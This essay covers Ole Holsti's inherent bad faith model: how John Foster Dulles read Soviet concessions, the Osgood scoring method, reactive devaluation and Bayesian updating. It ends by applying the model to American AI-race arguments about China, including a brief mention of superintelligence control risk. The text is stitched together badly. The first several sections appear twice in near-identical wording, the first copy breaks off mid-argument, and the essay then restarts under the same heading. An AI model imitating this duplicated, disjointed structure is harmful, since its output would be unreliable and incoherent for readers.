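# Holsti's inherent bad faith model and hawkish framing of AI races

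## Holsti's 1962 study of John Foster Dulles

The inherent bad faith model is a theory in political psychology about how people interpret an adversary's behaviour. A person who reasons this way presumes that the adversary is hostile and attributes its concessions, offers and restraint to weakness, necessity or deceit, so nothing the adversary does can count in its favour. The theory began with Ole Holsti's *The belief system and national images* (1962), a study of how US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles interpreted the Soviet Union. Political psychologists have since studied it more than any other model of how people see an opponent. American arguments about AI and China also raise the question of whether a rival's friendly move is evidence of its intentions.

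Dulles held office from 1953 to 1959 under President Eisenhower. Stalin died a few weeks after Dulles started, and the new Soviet leaders began a series of friendlier moves that Americans called the "peace offensive". Dulles therefore had to explain repeatedly in public how he interpreted a Soviet Union that seemed to be changing. He was a Presbyterian pastor's son, and American Heritage's *Which Way America?* (1971) recalls his unbending stance against "atheistic communism", in which he opposed the atheism as much as the communism. But he came to that stance fairly late. The article, which draws on his letters and on interviews with people who knew him, describes his hopes for cooperation with the Soviet Union during the war. Even in the late 1940s, he sometimes doubted that the split between East and West was permanent, and some militant anti-Communists thought him soft.

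### Images and belief systems

Holsti built on an argument by the economist Kenneth Boulding. Boulding (1959), in *National Images and International Systems*, held that the people who decide a nation's policy do not respond to the facts of a situation. They respond to their image of it. He made the point against a mathematical model by Lewis Richardson, in which the hostility of each of two nations changes at a rate that depends on the hostility of the other. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two levels of hostility, the model is

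$$\frac{dh_A}{dt} = f(h_B), \qquad \frac{dh_B}{dt} = g(h_A).$$

Boulding objected that A reacts to its image of B's hostility, which may be wrong. If the image is written as $\hat{h}_B$, the first equation becomes $dh_A/dt = f(\hat{h}_B)$. If $\hat{h}_B$ stays high whatever B does, B could give up its hostility altogether and A would carry on exactly as before.

Boulding thought that people with a wrong image of the world may revise it when their expectations fail. This can only happen if the image produces expectations that can fail. On Holsti's reading, Dulles's image of the Soviet Union did not, because he attributed Soviet threats to the Soviets' nature and Soviet concessions to weakness or scheming.

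Holsti distinguished a belief system, which is a person's complete view of the world, from an image, which is one part of that view, such as a picture of another state. Other writers of the time used the two terms more or less interchangeably. Images depend on the belief system around them, so it makes sense to study a statesman's religion and philosophy to learn how he will interpret a treaty. Holsti took from Boulding the complaint that the national image is "the last great stronghold of unsophistication", in which the enemy is all bad and one's own country is spotless. He took from the political scientist Quincy Wright the suggestion that many international conflicts are really between distorted images of states.

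Dulles doesn't quite fit Boulding's theory. Boulding thought that leaders in long-established nations mostly share the public's images, and that people form these in childhood, within the family. Dulles did get his religion that way, but he formed his image of the Soviet Union in late middle age, after much diplomatic experience, so it's hard to dismiss that image as simply inherited.

### From a sentence to a score

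To measure whether an image changes, Holsti analysed Dulles's speeches, press conferences and congressional testimony as Secretary of State. He used evaluative assertion analysis, which Osgood, Saporta and Nunnally (1956) had developed in *Evaluative Assertion Analysis* with some funding from the US Information Agency. The method estimates how favourably a text treats a person, country or idea, while keeping the analysts' own opinions out of the result.

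A coder first marks the text's "attitude objects", the names that English speakers disagree about, such as Pravda or Senator McCarthy. The remaining words have "common meaning". English speakers must agree that a murderer is bad and that friendship is good to be able to talk to each other. Osgood and colleagues count Communism among the disputed names, even though most Americans by then used the word as a term of abuse, because Russian diplomats speak English too. The coder then replaces every attitude object with arbitrary letters. The next person to handle the text reads that AZ has broken a promise to BY, without knowing which of them is the Soviet Union.

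That second coder rewrites the masked text as short assertions, each with an actor, a verb and a complement. Then come the numbers. A verb gets a plus if it ties the actor to the complement and a minus if it separates them, with a weight of 3 for an outright connection ("is", "has", "hates"), 2 for a probable or partial one ("tries to") and 1 for a mere possibility ("may be"). The complement gets a value from +3 (extremely good) to −3 (extremely bad). If $c_i$ is the value of the verb in the $i$-th assertion and $e_i$ the value of its complement, the score of the attitude object is

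$$\frac{\sum c_i e_i}{\sum |c_i|},$$

which always falls between −3 and +3.

Take an invented sentence: "The treacherous Soviet government may want peace." With the name masked, it yields two assertions.

| Assertion | Verb | Complement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZ / is / treacherous | +3 | −3 | −9 |
| AZ / may want / peace | +1 | +3 | +3 |

The products add up to −6, the weights of the verbs to 4, and the score is −1.5. Now change "may want peace" to "makes peace". The second verb rises to +3, the products cancel, and the score is 0. So the method does register a concession, if the speaker grants it without hedging. (A double negative works as one would hope: "AZ is not a thief" has a minus for the verb and a minus for the thief, and comes out favourable.)

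Some assertions connect two attitude objects, as in "AZ supports BY". The coders first work out BY's score from the ordinary words around it, then use that score as the value of the complement, so supporting a negatively scored BY lowers AZ's score.

Osgood and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on who turns the text into assertions, the step that leaves most room for judgement. Seven coders each did this for the same masked text, a Radio Moscow broadcast about the Korean War, and one coder did all of the later scoring. America scored between −1.5 and −2.2 for all seven, and China close to +2, about as one would expect from a Soviet broadcast. The scores for the UN General Assembly varied more, from −2.4 to just above zero, and the coders had extracted only about six assertions about it, compared with some sixty about America. This matters for a study like Holsti's, which must divide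 the record into periods to follow an image over time, leaving fewer assertions in each.

Osgood's technique has a single scale, from good to bad, and deliberately ignores words such as "happy" or "poor" that describe someone's luck. Holsti needed more than that, so he kept the method but sorted Dulles's assertions about the Soviet Union onto four scales. The first three measured how hostile or friendly Dulles thought Soviet policy was, how strong he thought Soviet capabilities were, and how successful or frustrated he thought the Soviets were in their aims. The fourth was the general evaluation, from good to bad.

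Holsti's scores measure what Dulles said, which may differ from what he believed because a Secretary of State has political reasons for his statements. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, notes that the demands of political leadership may lead decision-makers to voice fewer doubts than they have. He also criticized related work by Holsti and others at Stanford on the outbreak of the First World War, because he thought their way of quantifying documents did not accurately measure perceptions and intentions. The Dulles study is easier to defend in one respect, since it follows a single speaker through several years in the same job. If Dulles always exaggerated Soviet wickedness by about the same amount, the exaggeration would shift his scores without hiding a change in them. It would hide a change if he exaggerated more whenever relations improved, as a politician worried that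 his allies were relaxing might well do.

### What moved and what did not

Holsti's central finding is that the scales did not move together. Dulles noticed when Soviet policy became friendlier, and the level of Soviet hostility he described in his statements rose and fell. When he saw less hostility, he also tended to see a weaker and more frustrated Soviet Union. His general evaluation of the Soviet Union barely changed.

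The pattern suggests that Dulles accepted the evidence of a friendlier Soviet policy, since he did not describe that policy as equally hostile throughout. But he always attributed the change to Soviet weakness or failure, so he treated it as evidence about the Soviets' circumstances and not about their character.

The link between low hostility and weakness is, I think it fair to say, the less damning half of the result.

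## Holsti's 1962 study of John Foster Dulles

The inherent bad faith model is a theory in political psychology about how people interpret an adversary's behaviour. Someone who reasons this way presumes that the adversary is hostile and explains its conciliatory acts (a concession, an offer, a show of restraint) by weakness, necessity or deceit, so nothing the adversary does can count in its favour. The theory began with Ole Holsti's *The belief system and national images* (1962), a study of how US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles interpreted the Soviet Union. Political psychologists have since studied it more than any other model of how people see an opponent. The question behind it, whether a rival's friendly move is evidence of anything, also comes up in American arguments about AI and China.

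Dulles was Eisenhower's secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Stalin died a few weeks after Dulles started, and the new Soviet leaders began making friendlier moves that Americans called the "peace offensive". Dulles therefore had to explain repeatedly in public what he made of a Soviet Union that seemed to be changing. He was a Presbyterian pastor's son, and American Heritage's *Which Way America?* (1971) recalls his unbending stance against "atheistic communism", in which he objected to the atheism as much as the communism. But he came to that stance fairly late. The article, which draws on his letters and on interviews with people who knew him, describes a man who hoped for cooperation with the Soviet Union during the war and sometimes doubted, even in the late 1940s, that the split between East and West was permanent, and some militant anti-Communists thought him soft.

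### Images and belief systems

Holsti built on an argument by the economist Kenneth Boulding. Boulding (1959), in *National Images and International Systems*, held that the people who decide a nation's policy do not respond to the facts of a situation. They respond to their image of it. He made the point against a mathematical model by Lewis Richardson, in which the hostility of each of two nations changes at a rate that depends on the hostility of the other. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two levels of hostility, the model is

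$$\frac{dh_A}{dt} = f(h_B), \qquad \frac{dh_B}{dt} = g(h_A).$$

Boulding objected that A reacts to its image of B's hostility, and that this image may be wrong. If the image is written as $\hat{h}_B$, the equation for A becomes $dh_A/dt = f(\hat{h}_B)$. If $\hat{h}_B$ stays high whatever B does, B could give up its hostility altogether and A would carry on exactly as before.

Boulding thought that people can correct a wrong image of the world when their expectations fail. This only works if the image produces expectations that can fail. On Holsti's reading, Dulles's image of the Soviet Union did not, because Dulles attributed Soviet threats to the Soviets' nature and Soviet concessions to weakness or scheming.

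Writers of the time often used "belief system" and "image" interchangeably, but Holsti defined a belief system as a person's complete view of the world and an image as one part of it, such as a picture of another state. Images depend on the belief system around them, so a statesman's religion and philosophy can help predict how he will interpret a treaty. Holsti drew on Boulding's complaint that the national image is "the last great stronghold of unsophistication", in which the enemy is all bad and one's own country is spotless. He also adopted the political scientist Quincy Wright's suggestion that many international conflicts are really between distorted images of states.

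Dulles doesn't quite fit Boulding's theory. Boulding thought that leaders in old, established nations mostly share the public's images, which people form in childhood, within the family. Dulles did get his religion that way, but he formed his image of the Soviet Union in late middle age, after much experience in diplomacy, so it's hard to dismiss that image as simply inherited.

### From a sentence to a score

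To measure whether an image changed, Holsti analysed Dulles's speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress as Secretary of State. He used evaluative assertion analysis, which Osgood, Saporta and Nunnally (1956) had developed in *Evaluative Assertion Analysis* with some funding from the US Information Agency. The method estimates how favourably a text treats a particular person, country or idea, while keeping the analysts' own opinions out of the result.

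A coder first marks the "attitude objects" in the text, the names that English speakers disagree about, such as Pravda or Senator McCarthy. The remaining words have "common meaning", because people couldn't talk to each other unless they agreed that, for example, a murderer is bad and friendship is good. Osgood and colleagues count Communism among the disputed names, even though most Americans by then used the word almost as a term of abuse, because English speakers also include Russian diplomats. The coder then replaces every attitude object with arbitrary letters, so that the next person to handle the text reads that AZ has broken a promise to BY without knowing which is the Soviet Union.

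That second coder rewrites the masked text as short assertions, each with an actor, a verb and a complement. Then come the numbers. A verb gets a plus if it ties the actor to the complement and a minus if it separates them, with a weight of 3 for an outright connection ("is", "has", "loves"), 2 for a probable or partial one ("tries to") and 1 for a mere possibility ("may be"). The complement gets a value from +3 (extremely good) to −3 (extremely bad). If $c_i$ is the value of the verb in the $i$-th assertion and $e_i$ the value of its complement, the score of the attitude object is

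$$\frac{\sum c_i e_i}{\sum |c_i|},$$

which always falls between −3 and +3.

Take an invented sentence: "The treacherous Soviet government may want peace." With the name masked, it yields two assertions.

| Assertion | Verb | Complement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZ / is / treacherous | +3 | −3 | −9 |
| AZ / may want / peace | +1 | +3 | +3 |

The products add up to −6, the weights of the verbs to 4, and the score is −1.5. Now change "may want peace" to "makes peace". The verb rises to +3, the products cancel, and the score is 0. So the method does register a concession, if the speaker grants it without hedging. (Denials work as one would hope: "AZ is not a thief" has a minus for the verb and a minus for the thief, and comes out favourable.)

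Some assertions connect two attitude objects, as in "AZ supports BY". The coders first work out BY's score from the ordinary words around it, then use that score as the value of the complement. If BY's score is negative, supporting it lowers AZ's score.

Osgood and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the coder. They gave seven coders the same masked text, a Radio Moscow broadcast about the Korean War, and had each turn it into assertions. One coder did all of the later scoring, so the test isolated the extraction of assertions, the step that leaves most room for judgement. America's scores fell between −1.5 and −2.2 for all seven coders, and China's were close to +2, about what one would expect from a Soviet broadcast. Scores for the UN General Assembly ranged from −2.4 to just above zero, but the coders had extracted only about six assertions about the Assembly, compared with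 some sixty about America. This matters for a study like Holsti's because following an image over time requires dividing the record into periods, which leaves fewer assertions in each.

Osgood's technique uses a single scale, from good to bad, and deliberately excludes words such as "happy" or "poor" that describe someone's luck. Holsti needed to measure more than this, so he kept the method but sorted Dulles's assertions about the Soviet Union onto four scales: how hostile or friendly its policy was, how strong its capabilities were, how far it was succeeding in its aims, and how good or bad it was in general.

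Holsti's data measure what Dulles said, which may differ from what he believed. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, notes that the demands of political leadership may lead decision-makers to voice fewer doubts than they have. He also criticized related work by Holsti and others at Stanford on the outbreak of the First World War, because he thought their way of quantifying documents did not measure perceptions and intentions accurately. The Dulles study is easier to defend in one respect, since it follows a single speaker through several years in the same job. If Dulles always exaggerated Soviet wickedness by about the same amount, his scores would shift, but they would still show a change in his views. If he exaggerated more whenever relations improved, as a politician worried that his allies were relaxing might well do, the exaggeration would hide such a change.

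### What moved and what did not

Holsti's central finding is that Dulles's general evaluation of the Soviet Union barely changed, even as his views on the other scales did. Dulles noticed when Soviet policy became friendlier, and the level of hostility he described in his statements rose and fell. When he saw less hostility, he also tended to see a weaker and more frustrated Soviet Union.

Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile when it became friendlier, so he was not ignoring the evidence. But he attributed the change to Soviet weakness or failure, and therefore took it as evidence about the Soviets' circumstances, not their character.

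The link between low hostility and weakness is not very damning by itself. If the Soviet Union really did become more accommodating when it was in trouble, an accurate observer would have produced the same correlation. Dulles's unchanging general evaluation of the Soviet Union is harder to excuse, but it can also be defended. He objected to Soviet communism partly because it was atheist, which no treaty would change, and one can think a government wicked and still believe that it wants peace this year. So the charge that his belief was closed depends a good deal on how he handled particular friendly acts.

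The phrase "inherent bad faith" probably comes from Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who wrote on nuclear strategy and diplomacy. Holsti used it more precisely, to describe a way of processing information. In the inherent bad faith model, bad faith is part of the rival's nature, so any better behaviour must have some other cause. This differs from the common belief that a rival is acting in bad faith at the moment, which people would give up if the rival behaved differently for a few years.

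### The Austrian treaty and the troop cuts

Holsti's two main examples come from 1955 and 1956. The first is Austria, which the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France had occupied since the end of the war. At a conference in Berlin in early 1954, only five articles of a treaty to end the occupation remained in dispute, and the Austrians were prepared to pay $150 million for German assets the Soviets had seized. Time's *Revolving Defense* quotes Dulles telling the Soviets that if they joined in, "the whole world will rejoice". Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, replied with new conditions that would keep occupation troops in Austria until the powers had signed a German peace treaty and settled the status of Trieste.

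A year later the Soviets gave way. According to the Austrian Embassy in Washington's *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*, the new leadership under Khrushchev insisted on Austrian neutrality in talks that April, and Dulles, Molotov and the other foreign ministers signed the treaty in Vienna on 15 May 1955. The occupying troops left. Bischof (1992), in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, calls this the first substantial Soviet concession to the West in Europe since the war and says it carried considerable risks for the Soviet position in Eastern Europe.

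Dulles had asked for exactly this, but by Holsti's account he attributed it to the failure of Soviet policy in Europe and the weakness of the Soviet system. Bischof finds similar talk of Soviet weakness in the American deliberations, and also a "final thought" from Eisenhower that the real target of the "Soviet gambit on Austria" was Germany. Eisenhower's suspicion may well have been correct, since a free and neutral Austria made neutrality look attractive for Germany.

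While the Pentagon complained that events were moving too fast, Dulles demanded the authority to negotiate the treaty, and got it. He seems to have thought badly of the Soviets' motives and taken the deal anyway. The inherent bad faith model describes how someone interprets a concession, so a person who fits the model may still accept one.

The troop cuts are the clearer example. In 1955 and 1956 the Soviet government announced reductions in its armed forces. Dulles attributed them to economic necessity and suspected that the discharged men would go to work on more dangerous weapons. So he gave the Soviets no credit for the cuts and even saw them as a reason for greater alarm. His suspicion was not unreasonable, but if the Soviets had kept the men in uniform, Dulles could have called that a threat too, and it is hard to think of anything they could have done with those soldiers that would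 have reassured him.

*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles*, a later study of Dulles's public arguments, covers Soviet disarmament efforts and the "peace offensive" as well as his brinkmanship. It finds that he habitually credited good outcomes to his own efforts and blamed bad ones on things beyond his control. Such an argument is "self-sealing" because its advocate can reinterpret any objection as support. This adds to Holsti's account, because if a Soviet concession is taken to show that Western firmness is working, it becomes a reason for more firmness when it might have softened the policy.

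### The limits of a single case

Holsti presented his paper as a case study from a larger research project. He returned to Dulles in 1967 with "Cognitive Dynamics and Images of the Enemy", a chapter of about seventy pages, and an essay of the same title appeared in the Journal of International Affairs. Jervis cites the chapter in discussing when existing beliefs most affect how a person interprets evidence, which is when the evidence is ambiguous and when the person is confident in those beliefs. Dulles was confident in his beliefs about the Soviet Union, and the evidence about it was ambiguous.

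One case can show that a capable and well-informed official may talk about an adversary this way for years. It can't show how common the habit is, or whether Dulles would have kept it up indefinitely; Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* dates a change in Dulles's and Eisenhower's perceptions of the Soviet Union to 1956. It also can't show whether Dulles was wrong. Holsti allowed at the outset that a decision-maker's images may or may not be accurate, and scoring Dulles's words doesn't measure what the Soviet leaders intended.

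## When distrust is a closed belief and when it is justified

Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr went beyond Holsti's single case by comparing Dulles with President Kennedy and Henry Kissinger in *The "Inherent Bad Faith Model" Reconsidered* (1981). In *Henry Kissinger* (1984), Starr again compared Kissinger with Dulles, using content analysis of material from different stages of Kissinger's career. Kissinger is an obvious contrast to Dulles because he shaped détente, the easing of relations with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. But his deals with Moscow don't establish how he saw the Soviet Union, just as the Austrian treaty doesn't establish how Dulles saw it.

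Comparisons of this kind depend on what statesmen say and write. In *The Perseverance of Beliefs*, van den Assem (2000) studied how Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, interpreted the end of the Cold War. He used their books and articles, assuming that these contained their most carefully considered views, and he admits that this risks taking experts at their word. The risk is greater with a serving Secretary of State, whose speeches are part of the policy. Dulles's speeches, at least, can be checked against a private record.

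### What Dulles said in private

Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56* (2014) uses archival records to examine how Eisenhower, Dulles and their officials saw the Soviet Union after Stalin. For the first three years, the private record mostly supports Holsti. Officials took the new Soviet talk of peace as a trick, and some thought a friendlier Soviet Union was more dangerous than Stalin's because it would appeal to neutral countries.

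Politics could explain some of Dulles's distrust. Senator McCarthy was looking for officials who were soft on communism, and Washington worried that its European allies would relax too soon. But Ullrich finds that Dulles's view did not change when McCarthy's influence collapsed in 1954 or when West Germany joined NATO in 1955. He went into the Geneva summit that summer thinking of the Soviets much as he had in 1953. If he had taken a hard line only for political effect, one would expect him to soften it, at least in private, once these pressures eased.

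In February 1956, Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a closed session of the Soviet Communist Party's 20th Congress. In April, Dulles told C. D. Jackson, a former Eisenhower adviser, that the change in the Soviet Union went "quite deep." He said he had built a bomb shelter in 1951 but wouldn't bother to build one now. He even wondered whether the United States should still want to keep the Soviets at arm's length.

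His public line that month was much harder. About a week after seeing Jackson, he told the Associated Press that Western unity and pressure had caused the Soviet changes, and that the greatest danger would come when the West relaxed. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* describes this habit of crediting good news to one's own firmness. Robert Murphy, one of his senior officials, told a society of newspaper editors that the Soviets had made their recent concessions, including the Austrian treaty, only to gain an advantage over the West. Eisenhower had asked for some of those concessions in a 1953 speech to the same society.

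The conversation with Jackson doesn't prove that Dulles's speeches were insincere, because he was defending himself in private too. Jackson wanted a more active foreign policy, and Dulles spent much of the meeting blaming colleagues for the lack of one and claiming to have predicted the Soviet changes years before. He didn't know that Jackson was gathering material for a possible attack on the administration in Time. A talk with Eisenhower in July is better evidence of what Dulles believed. After riots in the Polish city of Poznań, he said that the Soviets could either let liberalisation go further or return to Stalinist repression and lose what they had gained in the West, which implies he thought they had moved away from that repression.

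Dulles's public statements differed from his private views, and this misled people at the time. In 1956 Louis Halle, a former State Department official who still had friends there, sorted American opinion into two groups: those who welcomed partial change in the Soviet Union, and the "all-or-nothing boys", who would accept only total surrender. He put Dulles at the head of the second group, although Dulles was privately moving towards the first at the time.

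An analyst who scored the speeches of 1956 could easily make Halle's mistake. So I trust Holsti's finding of an unchanging evaluation more for 1953 to 1955, when the private record supports it, than for 1956, when Dulles changed his mind but was slow to say so. He did reveal some of the change at a press conference that July, when he used language unexpected from him and looked forward to "a transformation of the international scene".

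Ullrich also argues that Dulles was no more rigid than Eisenhower or most of his subordinates, and that he changed his mind before many of them did. The main exception was Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow, who had been cabling since 1953 that something fundamental was changing. In general, the more time an official had spent in Moscow, the less likely he was to think that doctrine dictated Soviet policy. If so, a lack of good information partly explains what looks like a closed mind.

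The evidence for a lasting change of mind is weaker after November 1956, when Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary. Ullrich finds no sign that Dulles or Eisenhower went back to seeing the Soviet leaders as Stalinists, but there are few records either way, partly because Dulles was in hospital with cancer.

### The mechanism in experiments

Experiments, unlike historical cases, can hold the evidence fixed and change only what people expect. In one that Jervis describes, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People often took these cards for normal ones at first and needed a longer look to identify them. Once they had recognised one, they spotted others much faster. In another experiment he cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Their training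 had made them readier to see it, but they were not necessarily wrong, since an ambiguous picture may well show violence.

A closer parallel to Dulles is reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it (Ross, 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*). In the best-known study, Constance Stillinger, Ross and other psychologists asked American passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Everyone heard the same plan, but the researchers varied who had supposedly proposed it. When they named President Reagan, 90% of people thought the plan favoured the United States or treated the two sides evenly. That fell to 80% when they credited unnamed analysts and 44% when they named the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

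People with neither Dulles's theology nor his responsibilities will mark down a Soviet offer for being Soviet, and they aren't obviously wrong to. A passer-by can't work out what a disarmament plan would do to the strategic balance, and the name of its author is one of the few clues available. Gorbachev presumably wouldn't propose something that was bad for the Soviet Union. Jervis made much the same point in 1968 about the complaint that Westerners distrust whatever the Soviets praise. If you believe that the Soviets are aggressive, it is logical to be suspicious of what they like. The 46-point gap between Reagan and Gorbachev probably reflects both sensible inference and prejudice, but the experiment doesn't show how much of each.

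For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the public in the United States and China. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm even though neither wants conflict. The dilemma gets worse if each side knows that its own steps are defensive and can't imagine that the other side sees them differently. The researchers found signs of this thinking in both publics.

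They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. This helped less than scholars had hoped, and it could backfire when people felt that the rival threatened their interests or identity. One plausible reason is that people who already think the rival wants to dominate them will imagine wanting to dominate when they put themselves in its place. The participants were ordinary citizens, though, and officials who negotiate with the other side for a living may react differently.

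### Jervis's objection

People who explain distrust psychologically can easily assume that the adversary is peaceful. Anyone who distrusts it must then be making a mistake, and the only question left is which one. Jervis accused a school of Cold War writers of this. They explained the conflict as a spiral of misperception, in which each side mistook the other's fear for aggression, but they assumed, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union basically wanted to preserve the status quo. In his view, they disagreed with the supporters of deterrence mainly about what the Soviets intended, and psychology could not settle that disagreement.

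It can also be rational to hold on to a belief when the evidence seems to go against it. In 1795, the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had shifted its position. He knew that stars don't do that, so he crossed out one observation, put a question mark beside the other and missed the discovery of Neptune. But most odd observations really are errors, and an astronomer who gave up the accepted theory for each one would never get anywhere. Statesmen have an extra reason for caution because the other side may be trying to fool them.

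Jervis observes that Churchill, like Chamberlain, fitted every ambiguous fact into what he already believed. Churchill did not examine each Nazi move with an open mind to see whether the appeasers could explain it better, but he happened to be right. So waiting to see whether a belief turns out false won't show whether it is closed. Nor will catching someone interpreting an ambiguous event to suit his theory, because everybody does that.

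### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between stubbornness and caution easier to see. Let $H$ be the claim that a rival is hostile and $E$ some friendly act. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose an official starts out 90% sure that a rival is hostile (the figure is invented). How much an act by the rival should change that belief depends on how much likelier the act is from a peaceful state than from a hostile one.

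| Friendly act | Probability if hostile | Probability if peaceful | Belief in hostility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap gesture | 0.6 | 0.8 | about 87% |
| Costly signal | 0.05 | 0.5 | about 47% |
| Any act, to a closed believer | the same | the same | 90% |

Suppose an official is 90% sure that a rival state is hostile, and thinks a hostile state has a 60% chance of making a friendly speech and a peaceful state an 80% chance. After hearing such a speech, the official should still be about 87% sure that the state is hostile (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87). The change is small because hostile states make friendly speeches too. A costly signal is an act that would be too great a sacrifice for a hostile state to fake, and a single one lowers the official's estimate to roughly even odds.

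Dulles's different reactions to different Soviet moves make some sense in these terms. He discounted the troop cuts partly because the Soviets could easily reverse them, since a government can call soldiers back up in a few months. Ullrich, who takes the point about reversible concessions from the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson, argues that the attack on Stalin was harder to reverse. The Soviet government couldn't easily restore his reputation for infallibility after telling its own party about his crimes.

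Eight easy gestures in a row should still bring the official's estimate down to about 47%, the same as the one costly signal, provided that each is independent evidence. But people seem to be bad at adding up evidence this way. Jervis suggests that contradictory information is easier to absorb into an existing image when it comes bit by bit than when it comes all at once, because each piece is small enough to explain away. This fits Dulles rather well. He explained away the Soviet moves of 1953 to 1955 as they came, one at a time, but at the Party Congress of 1956 he faced a new doctrine and a disgraced Stalin together.

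A reasonable sceptic would question whether the gestures are independent. If all eight come from one plan to lull the West, they are a single piece of evidence, and the official should stay close to 87%. But the claim that the rival has such a plan needs its own support. Someone who assumes a plan whenever friendly acts accumulate will never count those acts as separate evidence.

By the same arithmetic, an act and its opposite can't both be evidence of hostility. If an easy gesture lowers the official's belief to 87%, the absence of that gesture must raise it, in this case to about 95%, so that the two results, weighted by how likely each is, average to the original 90%. An official who would become more worried if the Soviets cut their army, and also more worried if they didn't, should have been more worried to begin with. Dulles's reaction to the troop cuts comes close to this mistake.

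### Naming the evidence in advance

The practical test is whether the believer can name an act that would change their estimate of the other side. Jervis recommends a similar safeguard for decision-makers, who should try to work out in advance what would count for and against their theories. The timing matters because almost anyone can explain away a concession after it has happened, but it's harder to say beforehand that it would mean nothing, especially if you are demanding it.

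The act also has to be one that a peaceful rival might perform. Many Americans in 1956 would have accepted only the end of Soviet communism as a real change. A peaceful Soviet government would have refused this as firmly as a hostile one, so refusing was not evidence of its intentions. Halle remarked that Moscow would keep its aim of a communist world until it decided "to commit suicide at our behest". He thought it more useful to watch how the Soviets pursued that aim, particularly whether they still used force and subversion.

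An official can pass the test without becoming trusting. One who begins 99% sure of hostility and sees the costly signal from the table will still be about 91% sure. That is a lot of distrust, but less than before, and a second signal of the same kind would bring it to about 50%.

Jervis thinks statesmen tend to overestimate the hostility of other states, but he doesn't conclude that their policies should always correct for this, because trusting an enemy may do far more harm than distrusting a friend. If it does nine times as much harm, staying on guard makes sense as long as the chance of hostility is above 10%. So an official who supports the same defence budget after a costly signal may have taken the signal fully into account. To find out, one has to ask how likely the official thinks hostility is, separately from what budget they support.

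Failing the test is not conclusive either. Jervis concedes that it takes a good deal of knowledge to say precisely what a theory of another state predicts, and that most experts can't do it. An official who can't answer may not have thought about the question. I'd be more suspicious of one who names an act, sees the rival perform it and then decides that it doesn't count.

This is roughly what the Eisenhower administration did. Eisenhower asked for deeds in 1953, the Soviets supplied several, and in 1956 officials were still publicly dismissing them as manoeuvres. Dulles was also inconsistent about Soviet doctrine. He had studied Stalin's *Problems of Leninism* and, according to Van Oudenaren's *U.S. Leadership Perceptions of the Soviet Problem Since 1945* (1982), compared it to *Mein Kampf* as an aggressor's published plan. If Soviet doctrine predicted Soviet behaviour, a change in the doctrine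 should have counted as important evidence. But when intelligence reports described such changes from 1953 on, he dismissed them as tricks.

Dulles finally changed his estimate when Soviet leaders repudiated Stalin, who wrote that book. He told Jackson that he had written in 1950 that Soviet rulers might one day publicly disown Stalin, which would mean he had foreseen the decisive act six years in advance. Ullrich is unconvinced and attributes the prediction to vague wording and hindsight. Either way, Dulles's belief looks closed for most of the period Holsti studied, but he did revise his estimate in response to the repudiation.

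## How American arguments about an AI race read China's intentions

Nobody seems to have applied Holsti's model to AI by name. A critique of the American hawks would be the natural place to apply it, but Cankaya and Krys (2024), in *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power and benefit sharing*, mainly dispute a claim about technology. They deny that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will inevitably become a weapon and make the country that builds it impossible to challenge. Their objection doesn't depend on whether Americans read China's intentions correctly.

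Applying Holsti's model to American arguments about an AI race is an inference. Some hawkish writers explain Chinese offers much as Dulles explained Soviet ones, and some critics of race rhetoric make points similar to Holsti's. But the hawks have better arguments than the comparison with Dulles suggests, and some of those arguments don't depend on what China intends.

### The hawkish case

The best reason to distrust a Chinese offer is China's record on earlier ones. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describe that record in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). In 2006 China agreed to put an American reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, at the core of its nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole design data from Westinghouse,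 and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. China also voted for UN sanctions on North Korea and insisted it was observing them. In 2022 the G7, the EU and others asked China to stop helping sanctioned petroleum products enter North Korea, without success.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic call China a "bad-faith actor". They predict that it will offer cooperation on AI safety in return for looser limits on American technology, sign agreements that hold the United States back, break them, and then demand more concessions for keeping its word in future. Events could prove this forecast wrong, unlike much of what Dulles told the public about the Soviets.

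Their examples are good evidence about deals in which China gained by cheating, but AI safety may be different. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away methods for keeping one under control. A hawk could answer that safety work can't be separated from other AI work. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist quoted in The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), says it is hard to tell the data used to monitor safety from information that matters for developing AI. If he's right, safety cooperation could leak secrets much as the reactor deal did.

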